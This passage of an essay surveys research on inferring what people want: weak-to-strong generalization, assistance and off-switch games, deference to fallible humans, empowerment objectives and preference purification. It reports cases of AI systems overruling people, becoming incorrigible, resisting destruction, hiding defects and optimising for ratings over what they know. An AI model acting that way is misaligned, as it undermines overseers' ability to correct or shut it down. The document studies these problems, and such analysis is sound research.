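| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger and more recent models fitted people's answers better, but they improved much more slowly than on tests of mathematics and coding. If that continues, an AI's ability to find what people missed will grow faster than its ability to judge people as they judge each other. However, the scores cover topics ranging from physics to blame, so they don't show how well a model would explain someone's failure.

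Some models can adjust to how deeply an opponent reasons. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play repeated games against computer programs. In one game, the player was an employee who decided whether to work or shirk, and the program was an employer that decided whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players, and GPT-4.1 earned much less. GPT-4.1 caught up when it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents that reasoned to different depths and outperformed people.

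An AI needs this kind of adjustment to avoid judging people by its own ability. But the opponents were programs with a known goal, so GPT-5 only had to work out how they made decisions. In a closer test, a model would read descriptions of people failing at a task and distinguish those who found it too hard from those who weren't trying.

Models are also better at judging what people in general want than what a particular person wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well models judge which answers suit a particular user. Even the best frontier model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in all three subject areas. Larger models did not always do better. In one family of reward models, a version with 7 billion parameters beat one with 20 billion in all three areas. An AI may therefore correctly infer that people want a cure for cancer and still be wrong about whether a particular patient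 wants another round of treatment.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

After pretraining a language model, developers train it further on human judgements. A model that knows more than the people who made those judgements could learn what they were trying to convey or learn to repeat their mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a weak model in place of human teachers. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of which it labelled incorrectly. They trained a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do without the weak model's mistakes.

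They measured success by the share of the gap between the weak teacher and this ceiling that the student closed:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copied its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would recover none of it.

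The strong models nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered in 2023 with simple training |
|---|---|
| Language tasks, such as judging sentiment | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, and sometimes above 40% when the gap was small |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

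The worst results were on the task most like learning what people want.

Burns and colleagues also found that the students copied some of their teachers' errors. The students agreed with the teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the gap in ability was large, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell during training, because the student was learning the faulty labels too well. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

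As one remedy, Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It didn't help in every setting, and they were still far from closing the gap on chatbot preferences.

This remedy relies on an error model in which the teacher is wrong wherever the student confidently disagrees. That is reasonable when the question has a correct answer and the student probably knows it. But if an AI were already confident that people don't mind cancer, the same training would reinforce that belief when people's answers contradicted it. And if someone says which of two holidays she would enjoy more, a student that overrules her may be correcting a mistake or ignoring what she wants.

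Later work has tried to explain which errors a student copies from its teacher. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the others, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a related theory, in which the student outperforms its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes. Other researchers attribute the improvement to the student's greater capacity, to limits on how closely it can fit the labels, or to stopping its training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows how varied these explanations are, and studies a case where teacher and student are the same kind of model and training runs to the end.

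If students inherit the errors they can represent, human teachers may be worse than the experiments suggest. A language model is trained on millions of pages by people who misjudge risks and flatter themselves, so it can probably represent human errors very well. Burns and colleagues raised this concern, noting that their strong models may not have been able to imitate a small model's errors easily, whereas future systems will probably represent human behaviour in detail. They also warned that their students' training text already included human-level work, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out.

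Errors do more damage when circumstances change. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students of weak teachers still fall short of models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can ruin a student's learning when the new examples differ from the old ones. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies this problem in models that learn preferences. *Trust Functions* uses the weak teacher's internal activity to try to identify which labels to trust. A developer can do this when the teacher is a neural network, but not when the teacher is a person who rates answers.

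### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Optimists can reasonably argue that language models have made the original problem look outdated. The AI in the cancer inference is very capable but has no information about people beyond their choices. Real systems were first trained on human text, and they can explain why people's failure to cure cancer doesn't show indifference to it. A developer might not need to infer a reward function from human behaviour. She could ask for help in ordinary words and rely on the model to interpret her correctly, as it does with easier requests. It would be odd if a model learned to follow instructions only for tasks within human ability.

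This argument is strong as a claim about what an AI would know. An AI that had learned from human text would need to ignore a great deal of evidence to conclude that people don't care about cancer. The argument is weaker on finer questions, such as how much risk a patient would accept for an extra year of life, because the models' numbers conflict and people's statements are unreliable on such questions.

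But an AI can know what people want without acting on it. Soares made this point before modern language models existed. Maia-2 is a small example, since it reproduces blunders even when it represents the threat that a player would miss. The student models in the weak-to-strong experiments probably knew more than their teachers about many of the questions they got wrong, but their training rewarded them for matching their teachers' labels.

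The same experiments give some reason for optimism, because a simple change to the training drew out most of the model's knowledge on language tasks. But Burns and colleagues could measure that improvement only because they had the correct answers. Developers have no correct answers to check against for human preferences, so they may not be able to tell whether a model is acting on what it knows about people or on what earned it good ratings.

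Suppose a company uses specialists' ratings to train an AI to plan cancer research. The specialists tend to give low ratings to plans they don't understand, so the AI learns to propose familiar ones. If somebody asks it whether people want a cure, it says yes and explains why better than most people could. It then proposes another familiar trial, although it could have described a compound that works.

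## Asking people and deferring to them

Better error models and language models are meant to improve what an AI concludes about people. Other proposals are meant to keep the AI from acting on the conclusions it still gets wrong. For example, an AI that wrongly concludes that people don't mind cancer may do little harm if it asks them before turning the research hospitals into offices.

### The assistance game

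Most of these proposals build on the *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues, proposed the best-known version, which has one human and one robot. The game specifies the possible states of the world, what the person and the robot can each do, how their actions change the world, and how much to discount later rewards. It also lists the reward functions the person might have, with a prior probability for each. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows which function determines it.

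Assistance games differ from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the robot tries to maximise the person's reward instead of adopting it as its own. In his interview with AXRP, Hadfield-Menell illustrated this with a robot that watches someone's morning routine and adopts the reward function it infers. That robot would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it should make her coffee while she washes. Second, the person knows the robot is learning from her, so she can choose actions that teach it.

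Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, worked out how much such teaching could help in a simulated kitchen. A cook wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. She waits a turn. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a robot that expects her to teach it concludes that she wants soup. With four possible recipes, they calculated how often the pair would make the right meal:

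| How reliably the cook chooses | Robot learns by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Robot expects her to teach it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so a very unreliable cook can teach the robot almost nothing. The simulated cook also behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed. The 2016 paper assumed even more, calculating the best strategies for the two players as if a programmer could set both, which it calls "clearly infeasible in reality."

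### Why an unsure AI lets people stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether an AI would let people switch it off. The AI can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. An AI assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for its user. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 points to her, with every value equally likely.

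- If Rob books without asking, the average value is 10.
- If Rob does nothing, the value is 0.
- If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that she would like the hotel. In those cases it is worth 30 on average, and she says yes. Otherwise she says no and loses nothing. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Asking is worth 8 points more than booking because she rejects the hotel in exactly the cases where it would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses what is best for her, an AI never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. The gain depends on her choice being evidence of what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never be better than both other options.

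An AI that has made the cancer inference could benefit in the same way. It thinks there is only a 0.9% chance that people care, in which case making the cure is worth 10 points. Suppose that if they don't care, making it wastes half a point of laboratory time. Making the cure without asking is then worth about −0.4 points on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. Describing the cure and letting people decide is worth 0.009 × 10 = 0.09 points, so the AI should describe it even though it is almost sure they will refuse.

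That is a small gain, and it shrinks as the AI becomes more confident that people don't care. When the cure was worth 30 points, the AI's belief that people care fell to about one in 100,000. Describing the cure would then be worth 0.0003 points, and the AI would say nothing if interrupting people lost more points than that.

### Deferring to people who make mistakes

So far the person has always answered correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler has no idea when to stop it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

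Neth adds mistakes to the hotel example by supposing that the user gives the wrong answer with some small probability. She might misspeak, or be lying, or be wrong about what she likes. The table extends his example to four ranges of value that Rob might consider possible:

| Value of the hotel, according to Rob | Book without asking | Ask someone who never errs | Error rate above which Rob does better by not asking |
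|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −25 to 75 | 25 | 28.1 | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

The more confident an AI is, the more reliable people must be for it to have a reason to consult them. In the first row, Rob should ask even if the user answers wrongly three times in ten. In the last row, Rob has no reason to ask if the user gives one wrong answer in 5,000.

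A wider ability gap weakens the case for deferring to people in two ways. A very capable AI can predict the consequences of its plans better, so it will often be more confident, and people will make more mistakes when they judge plans they can't follow. People may still know something the AI doesn't, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this would be a reason for an off switch even if the AI knew the reward function exactly. But an AI that has read everything people have written will expect them to have such knowledge less often.

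The AI in the cancer example already fails this test under its own assumptions. With β at 1, it expects indifferent people to approve the half-point waste by mistake 38% of the time. Those mistakes would lose 0.19 points on average, more than the 0.09 it could gain, so it doesn't offer to make the cure.

Neth points out that an AI may want to hear a person's answer and still not defer to it. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 points to the user and that she errs 2% of the time. If she says no, Rob thinks there is an 84% chance that she would dislike it. But she would lose only 5 points on average if she disliked it and gain 45 if she liked it, so Rob still expects booking to gain her 2.8 points and books the hotel.

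Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that some disobedience is desirable. They compared a robot that follows every order with one that infers from the orders what the person wants and then does whatever looks best. If the second robot's model of the person is right, it does at least as well on average, and better unless she is perfectly rational. The more she errs, the more it can eventually gain by disobeying her, although it also learns more slowly because her orders are noisier. In their simulations, it obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

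This is a good reason to want an assistant that doesn't act on every slip of the tongue. But the proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct, and Milli and colleagues doubt that any real robot's model would be.

### When the model of people is wrong

Suppose the AI in the town with the old cemetery thinks that only residents' feelings about parking and short walks matter. The residents ask it to pave only the corner that has no graves. The AI reasons that they should want the whole cemetery paved if they like parking and shorter walks, and none of it if they dislike both. No combination of feelings about parking and walks makes the corner the best choice. The AI therefore treats the request as a mistake, however often they repeat it.

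Milli and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind can follow an order only if it is best under at least one reward function the robot considers. They found that the robot obeys too little if its list of things people might care about leaves out something they do care about, and obeys more if the list includes irrelevant extra items. They therefore recommend making the list too long rather than too short.

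They also suggest a way to detect when the robot's list is missing something. A robot that adopts whichever reward function makes the person's orders most likely should nearly always obey her first order, since it has no other evidence about her. If it would disobey that order, its list is probably incomplete, and it should go back to obeying her. Choosing the reward function this way also makes the robot's actions insensitive to errors in β. But the test catches only mistakes that show up early, and it doesn't suit an AI that has inferred people's preferences from centuries of history, because that AI already has other evidence when it gets its first order.

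Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined whether an AI that is learning what people value will obey a shutdown command. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) Such an AI has a reason to obey if the command gives it information about which actions are valuable. Carey built scenarios in which a programmer's errors in describing the possible rewards remove that reason. The AI then becomes incorrigible, meaning that it no longer cooperates when people try to correct it.

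The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether an AI overruling people is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey does. The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust the AI's model of people. An AI with the right model corrects people's mistakes by overruling them, but if the model is wrong, overruling them removes the best chance of correcting the AI's mistakes.

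*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people have limited rationality, an AI will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want. That uncertainty may not be enough to make it do so. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also points out that a very uncertain AI will defer readily but be too inefficient to be useful.

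*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game agent would reliably shut down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows everything she has observed. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on less, such as on one small, verified piece of the program working correctly, rather than on everything the AI believes about human preferences. He also discusses difficulties with simple ways of getting such a guarantee.

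Another objection is that an assistance-game agent can keep using an assumption about people after learning that it is false. In the original version, the AI works out the best strategy for both players and interprets whatever the person does as part of that strategy. Its model of the world may correctly predict that she will depart from the strategy, but the AI doesn't use that prediction when it learns her preferences.

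Suppose a woman can't solve a puzzle without a hint. Solving it is worth 10 points to her if she cares, the AI thinks there is an even chance that she does, and giving a hint loses 1 point. The hint is therefore worth 4 points on average. But the AI assumes she is a perfect player who would have solved the puzzle if she had wanted to. When she gives up, it concludes that she never cared and that a hint would only lose a point. This is the same inference as in the cancer example, and here it leads the AI to withhold the hint that would have shown it was wrong.

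The same fault can teach an AI that people like being deceived. Suppose it builds houses and hides any defects. A perfect player who objected to this would reject every defective house. A real buyer can't see the defects, so she accepts the house, and the AI concludes that she doesn't mind.

A programmer could replace the perfect player with a more realistic one. Fisac and colleagues did this by allowing for noise, but their cook still knew every recipe. To interpret the woman with the puzzle correctly, the AI needs a model of what she can work out, so deference depends on the same error models it was meant to make less important.

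Even a good model of people wouldn't guarantee that the AI would choose to learn from them. Neth discusses a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which says that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average if it maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An AI built to give extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Exact updating is also too slow for large problems, so a real AI would have to approximate it. An AI that thinks it might update wrongly can sometimes be right to refuse free information.

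Neth accepts that it can be rational for an AI not to rely on answers it expects to be bad, but says this is reassuring only if the AI's prior is reasonable. Making the AI unsure about the reward function was meant to spare people from having to write down the correct one, and a correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard to write down.

Neth shows that deference isn't guaranteed. How often it would fail depends on how confident the AI is and how often people mislead it. In the first row of the hotel table, deference holds up well. But a single failure could matter a great deal if the AI can do things nobody can undo. Neth borrows Russell's example of an AI whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that people would accept this, it won't ask them first.

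### Questions that separate "could not" from "did not want to"

When an AI defers, people say yes or no to a plan it has already chosen. It can learn much more by asking a question chosen for what the answer will reveal. To check the cancer inference, it needs a question that people who couldn't find a cure would answer differently from people who didn't want one.

Asking chemists whether they plan to make a certain compound, without saying what it does, would reveal nothing. Those who want a cure and those who don't would both say no. Two other questions do better, though by very different amounts. The percentages here are invented:

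| Question | Says yes if she wants a cure | Says yes if she is indifferent | Yes answers needed to raise the AI's belief from 0.9% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want a cure for cancer? | 95% | 90% | 142 |
| This compound may cure cancer, and here is how to make it. Will your laboratory give up a month's work to test it? | 95% | 20% | 5 |

The second question works better partly because it gives the chemist information she lacked, just as Bob could tell Alice about the allergy. It also asks her to give something up, so someone who doesn't care has a reason to refuse. As with the earlier survey, the calculation assumes the answers are independent, which they wouldn't be if the laboratories had talked to each other.

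A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the chemist might want a cure but not believe that an AI had found one, like the specialist who turned down the more unusual of two projects. The AI could then offer a smaller test whose result she can check herself. The further the AI's ability exceeds hers, the more of these tests it may need to offer before she can give an informed answer.

Engineers often have a robot choose the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. If the robot starts from even odds, it needs one bit of information to be certain. The first question would provide less than 0.01 bits on average, and the second about 0.48.

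*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applied this method to a small version of the same confusion. A person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee. She keeps the mug away from the laptop but has too much to think about to attend to how close it comes to people. A robot that takes her demonstrations at face value may conclude that she doesn't mind the mug passing close to people.

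The robot first sorts the features of the task into those the person demonstrated well, those she neglected and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes the third has almost no weight. Then it shows her pairs of movements and asks which she prefers. Since most of its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the most informative pairs tend to differ in those. It can also tell her which feature to watch.

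In simulations, the new method scored 13.0% higher than standard question selection after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The score measures how well the robot's top-ranked movements do under the person's true reward. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with two neglected features.

In a study with 12 people, the new method and the explanations each improved the result, and they worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants didn't clearly prefer having explanations, and one wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others. In simulations, the benefit of explanations sometimes faded as the questions went on, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the rest.

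These results are encouraging for a robot that has a short list of features and makes movements anyone can judge by looking. Merker and colleagues also told the robot which features people had neglected. In cancer research, an AI would have to work out for itself what people had overlooked, and it could ask about an overlooked feature only if that feature was already on its list.

Hadfield-Menell told the AXRP podcast that human cognitive limits restrict how much people can tell a machine about what they want at any one time. He regards assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis. In 2021 he said that building current systems as solutions to these games wouldn't meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because methods for tracking uncertainty weren't good enough for a system capable of posing such a threat.

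### Helping people without knowing their goals

An AI might not have to find out what people want if it could help them pursue whatever they want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an AI that considers a wide range of possible goals and tries to increase people's power to achieve them, without ever forming beliefs about anyone's actual goals.

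To measure one person's power, the AI takes each possible goal and estimates how likely she would be to achieve it if she had it, counting later success for less. It then combines these chances:

power = log₂ (sum of the squared chances over all possible goals)

Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of two goals she chooses has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone with four possible goals and a 50% chance of achieving whichever she picks has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The chance of achieving each goal is squared before the sum is taken, which favours a few reliable options over many unreliable ones. When the AI adds up power across a population, it gives more weight to people who have little power.

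The chances depend on how people really choose, so the AI would allow for their mistakes. For example, it wouldn't give someone an endless menu, because she would pick the wrong item more often as the menu grew. For a noisily rational person with β = 3, Heitzig and Potham's formula puts the best length at about 19 items. In their worked example, if people give the wrong order 10% of the time, the AI would ask for confirmation once. It would then obey, because a person whose orders it ignored would have no power.

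This approach could avoid the cancer inference. Dying of cancer stops people from achieving their goals, so a cure would increase their power whatever those goals were. The AI wouldn't need to know why they hadn't found a cure, or decide what Victor really wants from his donations.

But the AI still needs a model of how people would act if they had a given goal, and the ability gap can distort this model too. Suppose a chemist can either carry on as before or make the cure for cancer. If the AI assumes she knows what it knows, it will think she could already make the cure whenever she wanted. By its measure she has 1 bit of power and the recipe would add nothing, so it doesn't tell her the recipe, even though it no longer thinks she is indifferent to cancer. If the AI instead assumes she would have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding the cure if she looked for it, then by its measure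 she has almost no power, and the recipe would give her a full bit.

Heitzig and Potham warn that the AI could arrive at convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour, which they call "wishful thinking." An AI that overestimated what people could do with its help would think it was empowering them when it wasn't. They therefore have it choose better actions more often instead of always taking the one with the highest score, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. The approach is still theoretical, supported by proofs about small examples.

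Some of the behaviour Heitzig and Potham predict would also worry people who want to stay in control. The AI would usually let people pause it but would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose the power its help gave them. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham suggest combining the two approaches, so that the AI starts with no view about anyone's goals and gradually gives more weight to those that the evidence supports. As it learns more, it could become more useful to a particular person, but it could also do more harm by assuming she didn't want something that she had only failed to do.

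## When preferences conflict or do not exist

The remedies so far assume that people have preferences but make mistakes that hide them. An assistance game even assumes that the person knows her own reward function. Christiano has suggested that the question of what someone really wants may be ill defined, and in some cases he is probably right.

In other cases, there clearly is a preference behind the mistake. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of households that pay too much for energy because the tariffs are complicated. Every supplier sells exactly the same product, so we can safely assume that the households would rather pay less, but few choices are this easy to judge.

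### The smoker who doesn't know the risks

Should an AI buy cigarettes for de Font-Reaulx's smoker, who wrongly believes that smoking hardly affects his health? Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 5 points to him over his lifetime, and a serious illness would take away 100. If he thinks smoking raises his chance of illness by 1 percentage point, he expects smoking to be worth 5 − 1 = 4 points. If the true figure is 20 percentage points, smoking is actually worth 5 − 20 = −15 points to him.

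His wish to smoke depends on more basic wishes for pleasure and health, and the two calculations give these the same value and differ only in the risk. An AI that serves his informed desire is therefore serving his own values, and the informed desire is the better guide to what is good for him. But he probably also wants to run his own life, and an AI that quietly cancelled his cigarette order would ignore that. The AI should tell him the risk. If he believes it and quits, the AI no longer has to choose between his present desire and his informed one.

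The case is harder if telling him doesn't work, perhaps because he doesn't believe the AI or has asked it not to mention his health. If the AI acts on the informed desire anyway, it is relying on its own prediction of what he would want, and he can't correct it. An AI that knew far more than people do could very often justify overruling them this way, because most of what they want depends on some belief it could improve.

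He may also learn the truth only after years of smoking. He might then want to carry on and also wish he had never started. He would no longer be mistaken about anything, but his wants would conflict.

### Wants that conflict

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone could know everything relevant about both countries and still be unable to say which is better for her. The paper calls this a *preferential gap*, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor considers the two equally good.

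A small improvement to one option shows the difference. Slightly higher pay abroad would settle the matter if she thought the two countries equally good, but if there is a gap, she will probably be as torn as before.

An observer that assumes noisy rationality can't represent this. Suppose she changes her mind from day to day and favours each country about half the time. With β at 1, the observer concludes that the two countries are worth the same to her. If the higher pay is worth 1 point, it then expects her to favour emigrating 73% of the time. If she still favours each country half the time, it has to conclude that the extra money is worth nothing to her. It has again wrongly inferred indifference, this time without any ability gap.

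### One mug, two prices

In a 1990 experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it back at various prices. They asked other students to choose between a mug and each of the same amounts of money. Everyone would go home with either a mug or some money, so the two groups faced the same options. But the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers.

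The experimenters assigned the students to the groups at random, so the question itself probably caused most of the difference. A common explanation is that people feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size.

Suppose one woman would give both answers, and her AI assistant can sell her mug for 5 dollars. It should sell if the mug is really worth 3.12 dollars to her and keep it if the mug is worth 7.12. It seems irrational for the wording of a question to double the price, but that doesn't show which price is wrong. De Peuter and colleagues could check their model against people's separate rankings of voting districts, but the only obvious way to check what a mug is worth to someone is to ask her, and her answer depends on how the AI asks.

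### A question she has never considered

Suppose an AI finds a treatment that would cure a woman's brain tumour but change her personality. She would be just as happy afterwards, but she would lose interest in her work and most of her friends and come to love other things. She has never thought about whether she would want this.

De Font-Reaulx defines the value of an outcome to someone as how she would judge it if she encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. This works for the scorpion in the bedroom, because anyone who found one would react in much the same way. But the woman might be horrified before the treatment by the person she would become, and glad afterwards that she had it. The definition doesn't determine which of these judgements counts, so it doesn't work here.

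Her more basic values don't settle the question either. She wants to live, but she has never had to decide whether living this way would be enough. The AI might predict that she would accept if it talked first about survival and refuse if it talked first about her friends. Both predictions could be right even if she has no view yet.

### The rational self inside

Economists who study irrational choices face the same problem, because they traditionally measure how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer. Many have responded with what Infante and colleagues call *preference purification*. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive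 abilities and complete self-control.

Infante and colleagues argue that this approach pictures each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They call this agent the *inner rational agent*. If people had one, an AI could find out what they want by removing the effects of the shell.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose something similar without assuming an inner self. Roughly, their rule says that one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is framed. For the woman with the mug, it gives these results:

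| Offer for the mug | When she is selling | When she is choosing | What the rule concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dollars | Keeps the mug | Takes the mug | The mug is better |
| 5 dollars | Keeps the mug | Takes the money | Neither is better |
| 8 dollars | Takes the money | Takes the money | The money is better |

Bernheim and Rangel then exclude choices that people make while misunderstanding their options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look only left before crossing the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that the visitors want to be run over. The same rule would exclude the smoker's purchases if he had overlooked information available to him. The rule can't settle the price of the mug, because the woman understood both questions. In such cases, Bernheim and Rangel recommend living "with whatever ambiguity remains."

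Their rule is cautious, but its results depend on who decides which choices to exclude. They accept that nearly all choices made by young children and people with dementia may be suspect, and suggest using the choices of similar people who can process the information. An AI that judged understanding by its own standard might treat most adults the same way.

### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

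To test the idea of an inner rational agent, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a supercomputer's memory and knowledge of every published fact. They ask whether SuperReasoner would choose the same food wherever it was on the counter.

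SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can't find any principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it. We could insist that a rational person must have a fixed preference, but then SuperReasoner might have to make one up rather than find one that Joe already had.

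Infante and colleagues also argue that psychology gives no reason to expect an inner agent like this. Consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do. Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, but the deliberate kind need not be a rational self. It evolved later and seems mainly to help the automatic kind when it gets into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason why it should produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

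*The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that structural rationality can make sense of purification without an inner agent. This answers the complaint about psychology, but Joe could make his attitudes fit together either by always choosing the cake or by always choosing the fruit, so an AI that wanted to serve him would still have to pick one.

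Infante and colleagues accept a more modest practice, which they call *regularisation*. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier survey contradict each other. She may reasonably adjust the answers until they are consistent enough to use, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. An AI could do the same, but it would then have no grounds for overruling the patient if he woke up and disagreed.

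### What people would want if they knew more

The smoker's informed desire is a simple case of an idealised preference, meaning what someone would want under better conditions. The most ambitious version is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. He suggested that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were closer to the people they wish to be, and then act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

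This would easily cover a cure for cancer, because nearly everyone would want one under almost any improvement. It also puts the AI's greater ability to use in helping people get what they want, instead of treating that ability as a standard they have failed to meet.

But the result may depend on how the AI improves people. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, provides a real example. He considered two choices:

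1. 500,000 dollars for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 2.5 million, an 89% chance of 500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
2. An 11% chance of 500,000 dollars, or a 10% chance of 2.5 million.

Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. But if you remove an 89% chance of $500,000 from both options in the first choice, you get the second choice. So by Savage's own theory, a rational person should take either the safer option both times or the riskier one both times.

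Savage's first reaction was the popular, inconsistent one. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered lottery tickets, decided that he preferred the safer option in both choices, and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this reasoning, but they see no reason to think it led to the only correct answer. If he had trusted his second choice more, he could have changed the first one instead.

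To extrapolate Savage's preferences, an AI would have to decide which thoughts he would have and in what order. Yudkowsky's requirement of agreement helps, since it would let the AI act only on conclusions that many sequences of thoughts lead to. But the AI could then conclude little about questions like these, where the answer depends on the sequence.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution, because preferences also change for reasons other than learning facts. People get used to what is available, and they sometimes change their values on purpose, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better. More information wouldn't show an AI whether someone who has got used to poverty wants less than she used to or has only stopped hoping for more.

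### Preferences about preferences

Armstrong would build a preference from what people already want, including their partial and conflicting wants. Suppose someone says she wants money. An AI that assumes she knows her own reward function may take this as the full answer, but one that assumes she is simplifying will ask further questions, such as whether she would still want the money if she couldn't buy anything with it and everybody despised her.

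The AI would use people's preferences about their own preferences to decide which wants should count. In Armstrong's post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, something counts as a bias only if the person would call it one at some level. If a man is prejudiced but wishes he weren't, the AI should treat his prejudice as a bias, because higher-level preferences take priority over lower-level ones.

Resolving conflicts between preferences takes more than two levels of preference. In an old joke, a diner orders apple pie rather than blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waitress tells him there is also cherry. Most people would want to avoid choosing like this, so they might accept a rule that an option they don't take shouldn't affect their choice. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks the same rule, since her choice depends on the size of a slice she leaves.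 She would probably want an exception for politeness, and the AI would need to know that too.

This approach works fairly well for the informed smoker if he wishes he didn't want to smoke. It works less well for the woman with the mug. She may well want her price to be the same whether she is buying or selling, but the AI can't infer from that wish which price to use.

Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice about which of your choices to trust can itself depend on framing. In their example, someone makes one choice in advance and the opposite one when the moment comes. If she decides in advance which of the two to trust, she is as far from the reward as when she made the first choice, so she isn't a neutral judge. Asking her when she should make that decision raises the same problem, because her answer could also depend on when she is asked.

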